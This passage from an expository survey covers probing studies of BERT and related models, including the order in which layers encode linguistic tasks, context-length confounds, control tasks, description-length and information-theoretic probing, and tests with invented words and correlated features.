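It is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as they concentrate on a few layers.

Mixing weights show which layers the probe came to rely on, but not how early it could have given the right answer. For that, Tenney and colleagues used cumulative scoring. They trained one probe on layer 0 only, another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the full network. Each probe has access to everything the previous one had, so an improvement means that the new layer contributed something. Probing one layer at a time would be less informative, because a layer can lose information that an earlier layer had. The gain at layer $\ell$ and the expected layer are:

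$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{F1}^{(\ell)} - \text{F1}^{(\ell-1)} \qquad\qquad E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose a small model has three layers and the probes score as follows.

| Layers available to the probe | F1 | Gain | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | | |
| 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
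| 0 to 3 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The gains add up to 0.18 and the last column to 0.28, so the expected layer is 0.28 / 0.18, or about 1.6. This calculation leaves out the first 0.70 because the expected layer describes only the improvement from context. Many words are easy to label without context, particularly in part-of-speech tagging.

The formula also works properly only if scores never fall. If the model in the example had twelve layers, with no change from layer 4 to layer 11 and a drop of 0.01 at layer 12, the expected layer would be 0.16 / 0.17, or 0.94, which is earlier than the first layer at which the score improved. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) found small drops in the upper layers of two other BERT models and suspected that the probes had overfitted (adapted too closely to their training data).

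### The order of tasks in BERT-large

On both measures, Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech came earliest in BERT-large, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth as in BERT-large.

For many tasks, the measures pointed to different layers. The largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were mostly on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many labels from shallow statistics and needs deeper layers only for the harder examples. The highest mixing weights tended to fall on, or just after, the last layers that still improved the score. This makes sense if later layers keep most of what earlier ones added, because those layers would then be the most useful for labeling easy and hard examples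 together. The layer where BERT seems to work out semantic roles therefore depends on the measure, so the results support claims about the relative order of tasks much better than claims about their location.

Relation classification and semantic proto-roles had no clear location on either measure. Their mixing weights were almost equal across the network, and their scores kept improving through nearly all the layers, whereas syntactic tasks were concentrated in fewer layers. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT represents these semantic properties poorly or whether they are inherently harder to localise.

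Named entities fit the pipeline worst. The probe could label many of them after layer 1, but its labelling of others, perhaps those that require telling an organisation from a place, improved only in much later layers. In their summary, Tenney and colleagues put entities after parsing, whereas de Vries and colleagues read the same results as putting entities before dependency parsing. Both descriptions are understandable, because the average combines many easy names with a smaller number of difficult ones.

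Tenney and colleagues called their study exploratory. They had tested only BERT, and because finding a pattern did not show how the model used it, they recommended combining probes with tests of behaviour. That recommendation matters here because Elazar and colleagues (2021) found a different order of layers when they deleted information from BERT and measured how much its predictions worsened.

### When a later step changes an earlier one

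The order holds on average, but not for every sentence. Tenney and colleagues collected their cumulative probes' predictions for individual sentences, using a simple rule to pick out ambiguous ones. One begins *he smoked Toronto in the playoffs*. The probes first labelled Toronto as a place. By layer 2 or 3, according to the study's poster, the semantic-role probe had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". Between layers 3 and 7, the entity label changed from place to organisation, which is correct for a sports team.

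In their other example, *china today blacked out a cnn interview*, the words *china today* name a broadcaster. The part-of-speech label for *today* changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5. The entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5, and over layers 6 to 9 the role probe began to label the phrase as the agent of *blacked out*. These changes follow the pipeline order, but each replaces a label the probes had already assigned, which a classical pipeline could not do.

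Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use high-level information to settle low-level questions. The examples are consistent with that but don't establish it. The probes are separate classifiers, and if one changes its answer before another, that doesn't mean the first change caused the second. In the Toronto sentence, both changes could result from the word *playoffs*. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to alter the information about semantic roles in layer 3 and check whether the entity label still changed.

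The main result has the same limitation. The scores show that parts of speech become readable in earlier layers than dependencies do, but they don't show that BERT uses the parts of speech to work out the dependencies.

### Context length as an alternative explanation

Tasks differ in how much text they involve, as well as in linguistic level. Part-of-speech labels apply to single words, while coreference can connect words that are far apart. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the measurements of Tenney and colleagues but argued that differences in context length could explain part of the order. By context length they meant the amount of text a model must process to get the label right, but they measured it as the distance from the first to the last word of the spans the probe has to label.

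They ran seven of the eight tasks on BERT-base, leaving out part-of-speech tagging. For each task, they computed the expected layer on short examples only, then added progressively longer ones. The expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification. They then grouped the test examples by length (0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9 or more) and compared the tasks within each group.

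Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every group. Yet in a dataset whose entities all have lengths of 3–5 and whose dependencies all have lengths of 9 or more, dependencies come out later. Invented numbers show how this can happen with less extreme data:

| | Entities | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected layer for short examples | 4 | 3 |
| Expected layer for long examples | 7 | 6 |
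| Share of short examples | 90% | 20% |
| Expected layer overall | 4.3 | 5.4 |

For entities, the overall figure is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3, and for dependencies it is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4. These figures assume that context improves the scores for short and long examples by the same total amount. Dependencies are one layer earlier than entities at either length but 1.1 layers later overall, only because more of them are long. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

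To remove the effect, Slobodkin and colleagues compared two tasks as if both had the same mixture of lengths. The result is called the natural direct effect:

$$\text{NDE} = \sum_c \left( E_\Delta[t_2 \mid c] - E_\Delta[t_1 \mid c] \right) P(c \mid t_1)$$

The formula takes the difference between tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ at each context length *c* and weights it by how common that length is in $t_1$. With entities as $t_1$ and dependencies as $t_2$, it gives the correct difference of −1 for the invented numbers. In the real data, this correction made the difference between one pair of tasks more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers. For another pair, it cut the difference by 86%, from about 0.85 layers to 0.12. It also reversed the order of the tasks in some pairs.

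Slobodkin and colleagues also found that they could produce 196 rankings of the seven tasks by freely choosing the mixture of lengths for each task. One is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference, proto-roles. This ranking puts entities after semantic roles but keeps the other pipeline steps in the classical order. Other mixtures change the order of those steps too. For example, semantic roles had a higher expected layer than constituents at every length, but a dataset with very short semantic-role examples and very long constituents reverses them.

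The figure of 196 is only a limited objection to the pipeline account. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, so about 96% of them remain out of reach whatever the mixture, and at least some pairs of tasks must always keep their order. Many of the 196 also depend on datasets that nobody would collect. Part-of-speech tagging was not among the seven tasks, so the study does not challenge the finding that it comes first.

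Context length is also an imperfect measure of how much context a task requires. It is zero for a one-word entity such as *Toronto*, although the rest of the sentence is needed to tell whether the word names the team or the city. The measure works better for tasks with two spans. Even so, the study shows that a difference between two averages is weak evidence about the order in which BERT processes tasks. Coreference may well depend on later layers because the words it links are far apart rather than because it is more semantic. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend reporting the expected layer separately for each range of lengths, which would at least distinguish the two explanations.

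### Is layer depth the right thing to compare?

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the study by Tenney and colleagues and another by Jawahar and colleagues. Jawahar and colleagues had reported surface features in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning near the top. Niu and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for such a separation in either study. Their probe, GridLoc, also takes account of token positions, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the probe's starting weights.

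If two probes that differ only in their random seed put their mixing weights on different layers, the difference comes from the probe, since BERT is the same in both cases. Averaging over all the tokens in a sentence can also hide that the useful information is at a few positions. Niu and colleagues reported stronger regularities than those between tasks and layers, and concluded that BERT's internal structure does have a linguistic basis, but that depth alone may explain it poorly.

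*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021), which compares BERT with other models, identifies a more basic flaw in mixing weights. Each layer adds its vector multiplied by its weight to the blend, so its contribution also depends on the vector's length. If the vectors in one layer are a tenth as long as those in another, the probe needs ten times the weight for an equal contribution. A layer may therefore get a large weight just because its vectors are short.

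This happens in XLNet, a model that learns to predict the words of a text in shuffled order. Its starting vectors are far shorter than those in its later layers. Toshniwal and colleagues (2020) had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on the starting vectors for coreference, but Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the weights merely compensated for the difference in length. The problem is smaller in BERT, the model that Tenney and colleagues studied, because its vectors have similar lengths throughout, although Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences could matter.

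### Other training objectives

Fayyaz and colleagues avoided mixing weights by probing each layer on its own and measuring how well the hidden states compress the labels. Their coreference training set has 207,830 pairs of spans, each labeled yes or no. Sending these labels to someone with no information about them takes one bit each, or 207,830 bits. If sender and receiver both have the hidden states, they can train a probe on the first examples, use it to predict the next ones, and send only the information that the predictions leave uncertain. With BERT's layer 9, this takes about 45,000 bits, a compression of 4.58. Compression is higher when the probe learns from few examples, as well as when it ends up accurate.

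They tested the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. ELECTRA learns to detect which words in a text another model has replaced. These are the layers with the highest compression for the four tasks that belong to the pipeline:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Named entities | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Semantic roles | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Coreference | 9 | 9 | 10 |

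Coreference peaks latest in XLNet and ELECTRA and ties with entities for the latest peak in BERT, but semantic roles peak before dependencies in all three models, the reverse of the classical order. Single peaks are only weak evidence, because the curves are nearly flat around them. For semantic roles in BERT, for example, compression is 13.94 at layer 7 and 13.88 at layer 8. The table also shows where scores are highest, whereas the expected layer measures where they improve.

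Fayyaz and colleagues summarised each curve by its centre of gravity, the average layer weighted by compression. They found that linguistic information appears earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and later in ELECTRA. ELECTRA does not consistently peak later than BERT, so the difference between them comes largely from the upper layers. At the last layer, compression for dependencies is 13.62 in ELECTRA, 11.06 in BERT and 7.26 in XLNet.

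They suggest that the training objectives explain this. BERT and XLNet are trained to predict particular words, so their last layers turn general information back into word identities. ELECTRA is trained only to detect whether a word fits its context, so grammatical information remains useful through the last layer. The comparison cannot confirm this explanation because the three models differ in several ways, but it shows that linguistic information is not in the same layers in every Transformer as it is in BERT.

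However, the centre of gravity is poor at detecting a pipeline, because every layer compresses the labels to some extent, which pulls all the averages towards the middle. Computed from the layer scores, BERT's centre of gravity is about 6.3 for semantic roles and about 6.5 for dependencies, entities and coreference, while a completely flat curve would give 6. The tasks could become readable in a clear order and still have similar averages.

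### Other languages, and differences within one task

de Vries and colleagues repeated the layer comparison in Dutch. They used BERTje, a BERT model for Dutch, and multilingual BERT, which learned from Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Their four tasks were part-of-speech tagging, dependency labelling, entity recognition and coreference, and they trained two kinds of probe, one on single layers and one on mixtures. Both models roughly showed the order that Tenney and colleagues had found in English. The most useful layers for multilingual BERT were always earlier than those for BERTje, perhaps because choosing among the words of so many languages takes up more of the upper layers.

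For tagging and dependencies, de Vries and colleagues got nearly the same curves from Wikipedia text and news. This is some evidence that the order does not depend on the choice of text. It answers Slobodkin and colleagues' objection only if the two sources also differ in how far apart linked words are.

De Vries and colleagues then examined part-of-speech tagging, supposedly the simplest step. They trained 26 probes, one for each of the 13 sets of vectors in each of the two models. About 85% of the test words were tagged correctly by all 26 probes. Results on the remaining 1,720 words showed that tagging does not happen at one depth. For closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, scores rose over about six layers and then stayed level. Nouns were easy to recognise in early layers, verbs took more layers, and adjectives and adverbs became harder again to recognise in later layers.

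Some words lost their correct tag in the middle layers and regained it later. For example, the probes on BERTje tagged the adjective *Duitstalig* ("German-speaking") correctly in the early layers, as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and correctly again after that. The error is somewhat understandable, since the word refers to a named language. It suggests that the middle layers group words partly by meaning, even where that makes grammatical classes harder to separate.

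These results are hard to reconcile with a literal pipeline. A classical tagger assigns a label once and passes it to the next step, whereas the information needed to assign that label rises and falls across BERTje's layers.

### Building a tree from the bottom up

The pipeline treats parsing as one step, but a model could build some parts of a tree before others. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) traced how BERT builds syntactic structure across its layers. They distinguished small structures, such as a subject noun phrase, from the large structure that connects the main verb to its direct dependents. In *Anna fed the dog before she left*, the link between *the* and *dog* belongs to a small structure, and the links from *fed* to *Anna*, *dog* and *left* form the large one.

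The small structures became decodable in lower layers, and the large one in higher layers. Someya and colleagues also compared these layers with BERT's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, such as the choice between *barks* and *bark*. BERT's accuracy was related to the layers at which the large structure appeared, which suggests that there is a best point in the network to assemble it.

A bottom-up order is plausible on linguistic grounds, and the comparison with agreement connects it to behaviour, which most layer studies don't do. But the distance between words could explain the order here too. Links inside a noun phrase are usually short, while a main verb can be far from its subject or from the verb of another clause. If short links become readable in earlier layers than long ones, for whatever reason, small structures will appear to come before large ones. Comparing short and long links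 within each kind of structure would separate the two explanations.

### Does the pipeline hold in newer models?

Li and Subramani examined whether this order also holds in the GPT-style models that have replaced BERT. They studied 25 models, from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, but the two main versions of their paper support different conclusions. The October 2025 preprint, *Echoes of BERT*, used eight linguistic tasks in English and reported that the models follow the pipeline, with syntax in early layers, semantic and entity information in the middle, and information about longer stretches of discourse in later layers.

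The version for ACL 2026, a conference on language processing, has a new title and focuses on lexical identity and inflection in six languages. Lexical identity is the dictionary word behind a form, such as *feed* for *fed*, and inflection covers features such as tense and number. Li and Subramani found that a linear probe could recover inflection throughout the network, while lexical identity was prominent in the early layers and weakened with depth.

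Neither result shows a pipeline. If inflection is about equally readable in every layer, it has no particular place in a sequence. Lexical identity starts high and declines with depth, as expected when the input consists of word tokens and the output has to predict a different word. The later version therefore doesn't confirm the order in newer models, but it doesn't refute it either, because it doesn't study parsing, semantic roles or coreference. Li and Subramani's evidence for the classical order in modern models is still the earlier preprint, where context length is as much of a concern as it was for BERT.

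The ACL version adds that a layer's probe accuracy doesn't always indicate how well steering works there. Li and Subramani tried to steer the models by changing their hidden states, and measured how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use in each layer. In some models, they use far fewer dimensions in the middle of the network. Steering worked less well in those layers, although the probes remained as accurate as before.

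## Control experiments: does the model know the structure, or does the probe learn it?

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe could learn from its training sentences that *dog* is a noun and *the* is a determiner, recognise those words in the hidden states of new sentences, and score well even if the language model had learned no grammar. A larger probe with plenty of labelled data could also learn parts of the parsing task. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether the language model had learned grammar or the probe learned enough in training to score well without it.

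### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on labels that have nothing to do with grammar. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 Penn Treebank tags at random and used it for every occurrence of that word. *Dog* might be labelled a preposition in every sentence, and *fed* a determiner. The probe can get these labels right only by identifying the word from its hidden state and recalling its tag, so it can only guess on words that never appeared in training.

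They called this a control task. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

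ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights. The network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has over a million. The extra weights raise accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so they mostly help the probe memorise, though even the linear probe memorises a good deal.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependencies. In the real task, the probe identifies the word that each word depends on. The control randomly assigns each word type one of three fixed behaviours, which are attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe, a bilinear one that compares two vectors through a single matrix, scored 89.0 on real dependencies and 82.4 on the control. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0, so it learned the arbitrary assignments slightly better than the real dependencies.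 These selectivities aren't comparable with those for parts of speech, because a control with three possible behaviours is easier than one with 45.

Dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the probe's input during training, was the most popular way to limit probes, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity. A much smaller hidden layer worked better, raising the one-layer network's selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points. But for dependencies, the networks remained more accurate than the bilinear probe in some settings that Hewitt and Liang had chosen for selectivity. They concluded that ELMo holds some information about trees in a form that a bilinear probe cannot extract.

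The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The larger one often tagged *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often tagged such names correctly. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined separate cues for plurals and names into a category of its own.

Selectivity also complicates the comparison of layers. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity may be easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy doesn't mean that it represents parts of speech better.

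The same example shows a weakness in selectivity. The probe was the same on both layers, so the difference in control accuracy must come from the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) develops this objection. Its probe, which prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would be the worst of the probes compared, yet a comparison with randomly initialised models had ranked it as the most selective. Random tags are assigned by word, and hidden states encode words, so a language model's training can help with the control task too. Selectivity is therefore sound for choosing between probes on the same hidden states, but doubtful for ranking layers or models.

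A control task also tests only for the shortcut its designer had in mind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will restore a correct answer when transplanted. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every position a single random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they must detect more than position.

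### Untrained encoders as a baseline

Another approach keeps the real labels and replaces the language model with a copy that has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared recurrent networks trained on several tasks with networks whose weights were still random. They also varied how much labelled data the probe received. These are part-of-speech accuracies in percent, with the best trained language model in each row:

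| Share of the probe's training data | Untrained network | Trained language model | Each word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

Training the language model seems to add just over three points with all the data and twenty with 1% of it. With 1%, the untrained network did worse than looking up each word's usual tag. The pattern was similar for supertagging, which assigns one of 1,327 labels describing how a word combines with its neighbours. The trained model's lead grew from about 8 points with all the data to about 23 with 1%.

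Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that a random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so each hidden state still contains traces of the surrounding words. With enough examples, a probe can memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. They tested this by training probes to name a neighbouring word from a single hidden state, and the untrained networks did better than every trained one. The trained models' lead in tagging therefore cannot come from a better record of the neighbouring words, which makes it good evidence that they learned something about grammatical categories.

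However, a researcher can make the gap between trained and untrained networks look small or large by changing the amount of data, and the experiment provides no way to tell which amount is right.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, removed that choice by counting how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If sender and receiver share a probe *p*, the cost of the labels $y_i$ given the hidden states $x_i$ is:

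$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.5, encoding that tag takes one bit. At 0.99 it takes about 0.014 bits, and at 0.01 about 6.6. But the receiver doesn't start with the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it. Voita and Titov accounted for these bits in two ways.

The online code is the scheme that Fayyaz and colleagues later used to compare layers, in which both sides keep retraining the probe on the labels sent so far. The labels go out in *S* blocks. The first $t_1$ labels cost the full price, which is $\log_2 K$ bits each when there are *K* possible labels, and every later block costs only what the latest probe leaves uncertain:

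$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

The first block was 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent then roughly doubled at each step. A probe that learns slowly makes mistakes on the early blocks that add many bits to the code length, even if it is excellent by the end.

The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

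$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[ L_{p_\theta} \right]$$

Here α is a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term grows when fitting the data requires moving the weights away from α or setting them precisely, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, averaged over β. Weights that hardly affect the predictions add few bits, and training prunes units that add more bits than they save in encoding the labels.

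Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. Encoding the tags without a probe would take roughly 5 million bits. The table gives the variational code lengths in thousands of bits and the accuracies of a standard probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Bits, real tags | Bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
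| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take far more bits to encode. Real tags follow patterns that a small probe can capture, while random tags have to be memorized word by word. At layer 1, pruning reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random tags. Accuracy measures only how often the probe is right, so it doesn't show whether the probe learned a few patterns or memorized each word's tag.

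Description length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy gave the wrong result when comparing real and random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while description length gave the right one in all ten. Changing the random seed could also reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 when they were ranked by accuracy, but not when they were ranked by description length.

For constituents, the online code took 1,149 thousand bits with ELMo's starting vectors (75.9% accuracy), 1,081 thousand with an untrained network on top of those vectors (77.6%), and 570 thousand with the trained first layer (86.4%). Random layers therefore shortened the code very little, while the trained first layer halved its length.

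Voita and Titov report that their two codes agree, and the codes mostly do, but coreference is an exception. At layer 2, the variational code is slightly shorter for the untrained network (54.3 against 56.8 thousand bits), while the online code is clearly shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). Small differences in description length therefore call for some caution too.

### The sentence already contains the information

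A more radical objection applies to every probe, however well controlled. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the common description of probing as a way to find out how much information hidden states contain about a linguistic property. Information theory has a standard measure for this, mutual information:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

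*T* is the label and *R* the hidden state. $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains for someone who knows the hidden state and makes the best possible use of it. A real probe *q* makes imperfect use of it, so its average cost in bits, $H_q(T \mid R)$, can only be equal or higher. This gives a lower bound:

$$I(T; R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A more accurate probe gives a bound closer to the true value. Researchers who want to measure information should therefore use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the hidden states encode structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a false choice, because one finds the information by learning to predict the labels from the hidden states.

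The next step undermines the measurement itself. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence *S* and nothing else that varies. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation on *S* can add information about *T*, so the hidden states contain at most as much information about the parse as the sentence does. They also contain no less, provided that different sentences always produce different vectors. That is a mild assumption for lists of real numbers, if one ignores rounding. The sentence is then recoverable in principle, and the two quantities are equal:

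$$I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S)) = I(T; S)$$

On this measure, BERT has no advantage over the plain text, and a trained network has none over a random network that also keeps all sentences distinct.

Pimentel and colleagues suggested measuring what context contributes instead. They compared the information in BERT's hidden states with the information in fixed vectors for the same words. BERT gave a higher estimate for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It gave a higher estimate for dependency labels in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. They concluded that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative test, because most words are hardly ambiguous.

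These are estimates. The true gain from context can never be negative, but an estimate can be, because its error is the difference between how badly the two probes fit their data. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) analyzes the same error term and notes that it is small when both probes fit about equally well. A failure to find a gain in six languages could thus partly reflect the difficulty of training a probe on BERT's vectors.

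The usual reply is that probing measures how easy information is to extract, not how much of it there is. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so writing it as 89 × 97 adds no information, but it saves the work of factoring. Similarly, a small matrix may be able to extract a parse from hidden states, while extracting it from the raw text would take a full parser. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a formal definition of ease of extraction. Description length, which Voita and Titov had already proposed, comes close to one because it is short only if the information is present and a simple probe can find it.

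The reply succeeds for comparisons. In theory, the trained and untrained versions of ELMo can preserve the same information about constituents, yet the trained version needs about half as many bits. Training produced that difference, and mutual information cannot measure it.

Measuring ease of extraction works less well for absolute claims. Ease depends on the probe, and Voita and Titov's ten probe designs were all small networks of the same general kind. Another family of probes might rank two models differently, and there is no particular number of bits at which a model counts as knowing syntax. Simple probes do have one justification that doesn't depend on taste. Each Transformer layer begins its attention step by multiplying vectors by matrices, so information that a linear probe can read is already in a form that later layers could use, though this doesn't show that they use it.

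### Sentences made of invented words

A probe that memorises nothing may still rely on information other than syntax. In *Anna fed the dog*, for example, it could use the fact that people feed dogs to link *fed* and *dog*, without any information about grammatical objects.

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) built Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the English Web Treebank's test sentences with invented words in the same grammatical form. For example, *The dog near the trees barks* could become *The slunt near the glorps thrims*. The correct syntax tree stays the same, so a probe that extracts only syntax should do as well on these sentences as on the originals.

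Using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, they trained two probes on ordinary sentences: the structural probe and the parser of the same size that Hall Maudslay and colleagues had compared with it. The parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented words, though on BERT it still beat the best uninformed baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe did worse. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. On the invented words, BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

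Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that these probes rely partly on meaning and that nobody should cite them as evidence about syntax alone. They draw no conclusion about the models, because the probes were not trained on invented words. A fairer test would include such words in the training sentences, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had too few of them. BERT's tokeniser also has to cut *glorps* into pieces that rarely occur together, so the hidden states may be worse than usual. The drop could therefore come from the loss of meaning, from testing the probe on vectors unlike those it was trained on, or from the model's poorer handling of unfamiliar words. The probes still lead the baselines by 20 points on mostly meaningless sentences, which is hard to explain without some encoding of word order, endings and function words beyond what the baselines capture.

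They also point out how little syntactic detail these probes have to predict. Five words can form only 125 different trees if links have no direction or label, and some of those trees are far more common than others. Adding directions and labels raises the number to over a billion.

### Properties that occur together

A probe can separate two classes perfectly and still respond to a distracting property. Meaning and syntax are one case of this problem. Suppose a property *T* and a distracting property *N* each take the value 0 or 1. One probe returns *T* as its score, and another returns *T* + 0.5*N*. Both separate the classes perfectly, since the second gives every positive case a score of at least 1 and every negative case at most 0.5, but only the second probe's score changes when *N* changes.

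The example is adapted from Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which measured the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one test, probes were trained to score opinions about service in restaurant reviews. Opinions about food agreed with opinions about service in 90% of the training data. Klein then ran the probes on reviews in which people had rewritten only the comments about food. Among the Qwen probes that were statistically as accurate as the best, this edit moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, changing only the person's gender moved the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the corresponding gap.

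A probe's accuracy did not reliably show how sensitive it was to the distraction, since the two were positively correlated in some settings and negatively correlated in others. Training on data in which the two properties were independent removed most of the systematic shift, though less completely for the restaurant reviews. Choosing the probe that did best on examples where the two properties disagree also helped, but slightly lowered accuracy.

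None of Klein's tests involves syntax, but treebanks also contain many correlated properties. Linked words are usually close together, subjects usually come before their verbs, and long sentences have deep trees. Conneau and colleagues removed the correlation between sentence length and tree depth from their data, and Klein's results suggest that probes for other properties need the same control.

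Another way to deal with correlated properties is to turn the probe round. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predict the hidden state from a list of known features, using linear regression. They call this an encoding probe. Its error is the share of variation in the hidden states that the features leave unexplained:

$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

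$SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared prediction errors, and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total squared variation around the average. Shen and colleagues fit the regression with all the features, remove one group, fit it again, and take the rise in error as that group's own contribution. If the error were 50% of the total variation with all the features and 53% without the syntactic ones, syntax would explain 3% of the total variation beyond what the other features explain. If syntactic information were only a by-product of word identity, removing the syntactic features would not raise the error.

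They applied this to about 180,000 token vectors from BERT-base, using fixed word vectors to represent the lexicon. The error rose when they removed either syntax or the lexicon, and it rose more when they removed the lexicon. They conclude that syntax makes an independent contribution.

That conclusion needs qualifying because their syntactic group includes the word's position and the length of the sentence, as well as part of speech, dependency label and depth in the tree. BERT adds a position vector to every token at the start, so removing this group would increase the error even if BERT encoded no grammar. Putting position and length in a separate group would resolve this problem. The syntactic features may also capture some of how a word's meaning varies with context, which fixed word vectors leave out. Shen and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking of lexicon and syntax,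 since a group's contribution depends on how many features it has and how rich they are.

### Trees without a trained probe

Researchers can avoid the risk that a probe learns the task by studying attention weights directly, since every attention head already assigns a weight to each pair of words. Clark and colleagues (2019) treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a simple parser that links each word to whichever word gets its highest attention weight. Some heads matched particular relations well, such as the link from a direct object to its verb or from a determiner to its noun, but no single head recovered whole trees.

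Evidence from attention heads depends less on training than evidence from a probe, but finding the right head for each relation still requires annotated sentences. With 144 heads to choose from, a few will match a common relation by chance or because they always attend to the previous word. A fair comparison is therefore with a baseline that always picks the word at the best fixed distance for that relation. A high attention weight also shows only which word a head draws from, not what information it passes on, which depends on the value vectors.

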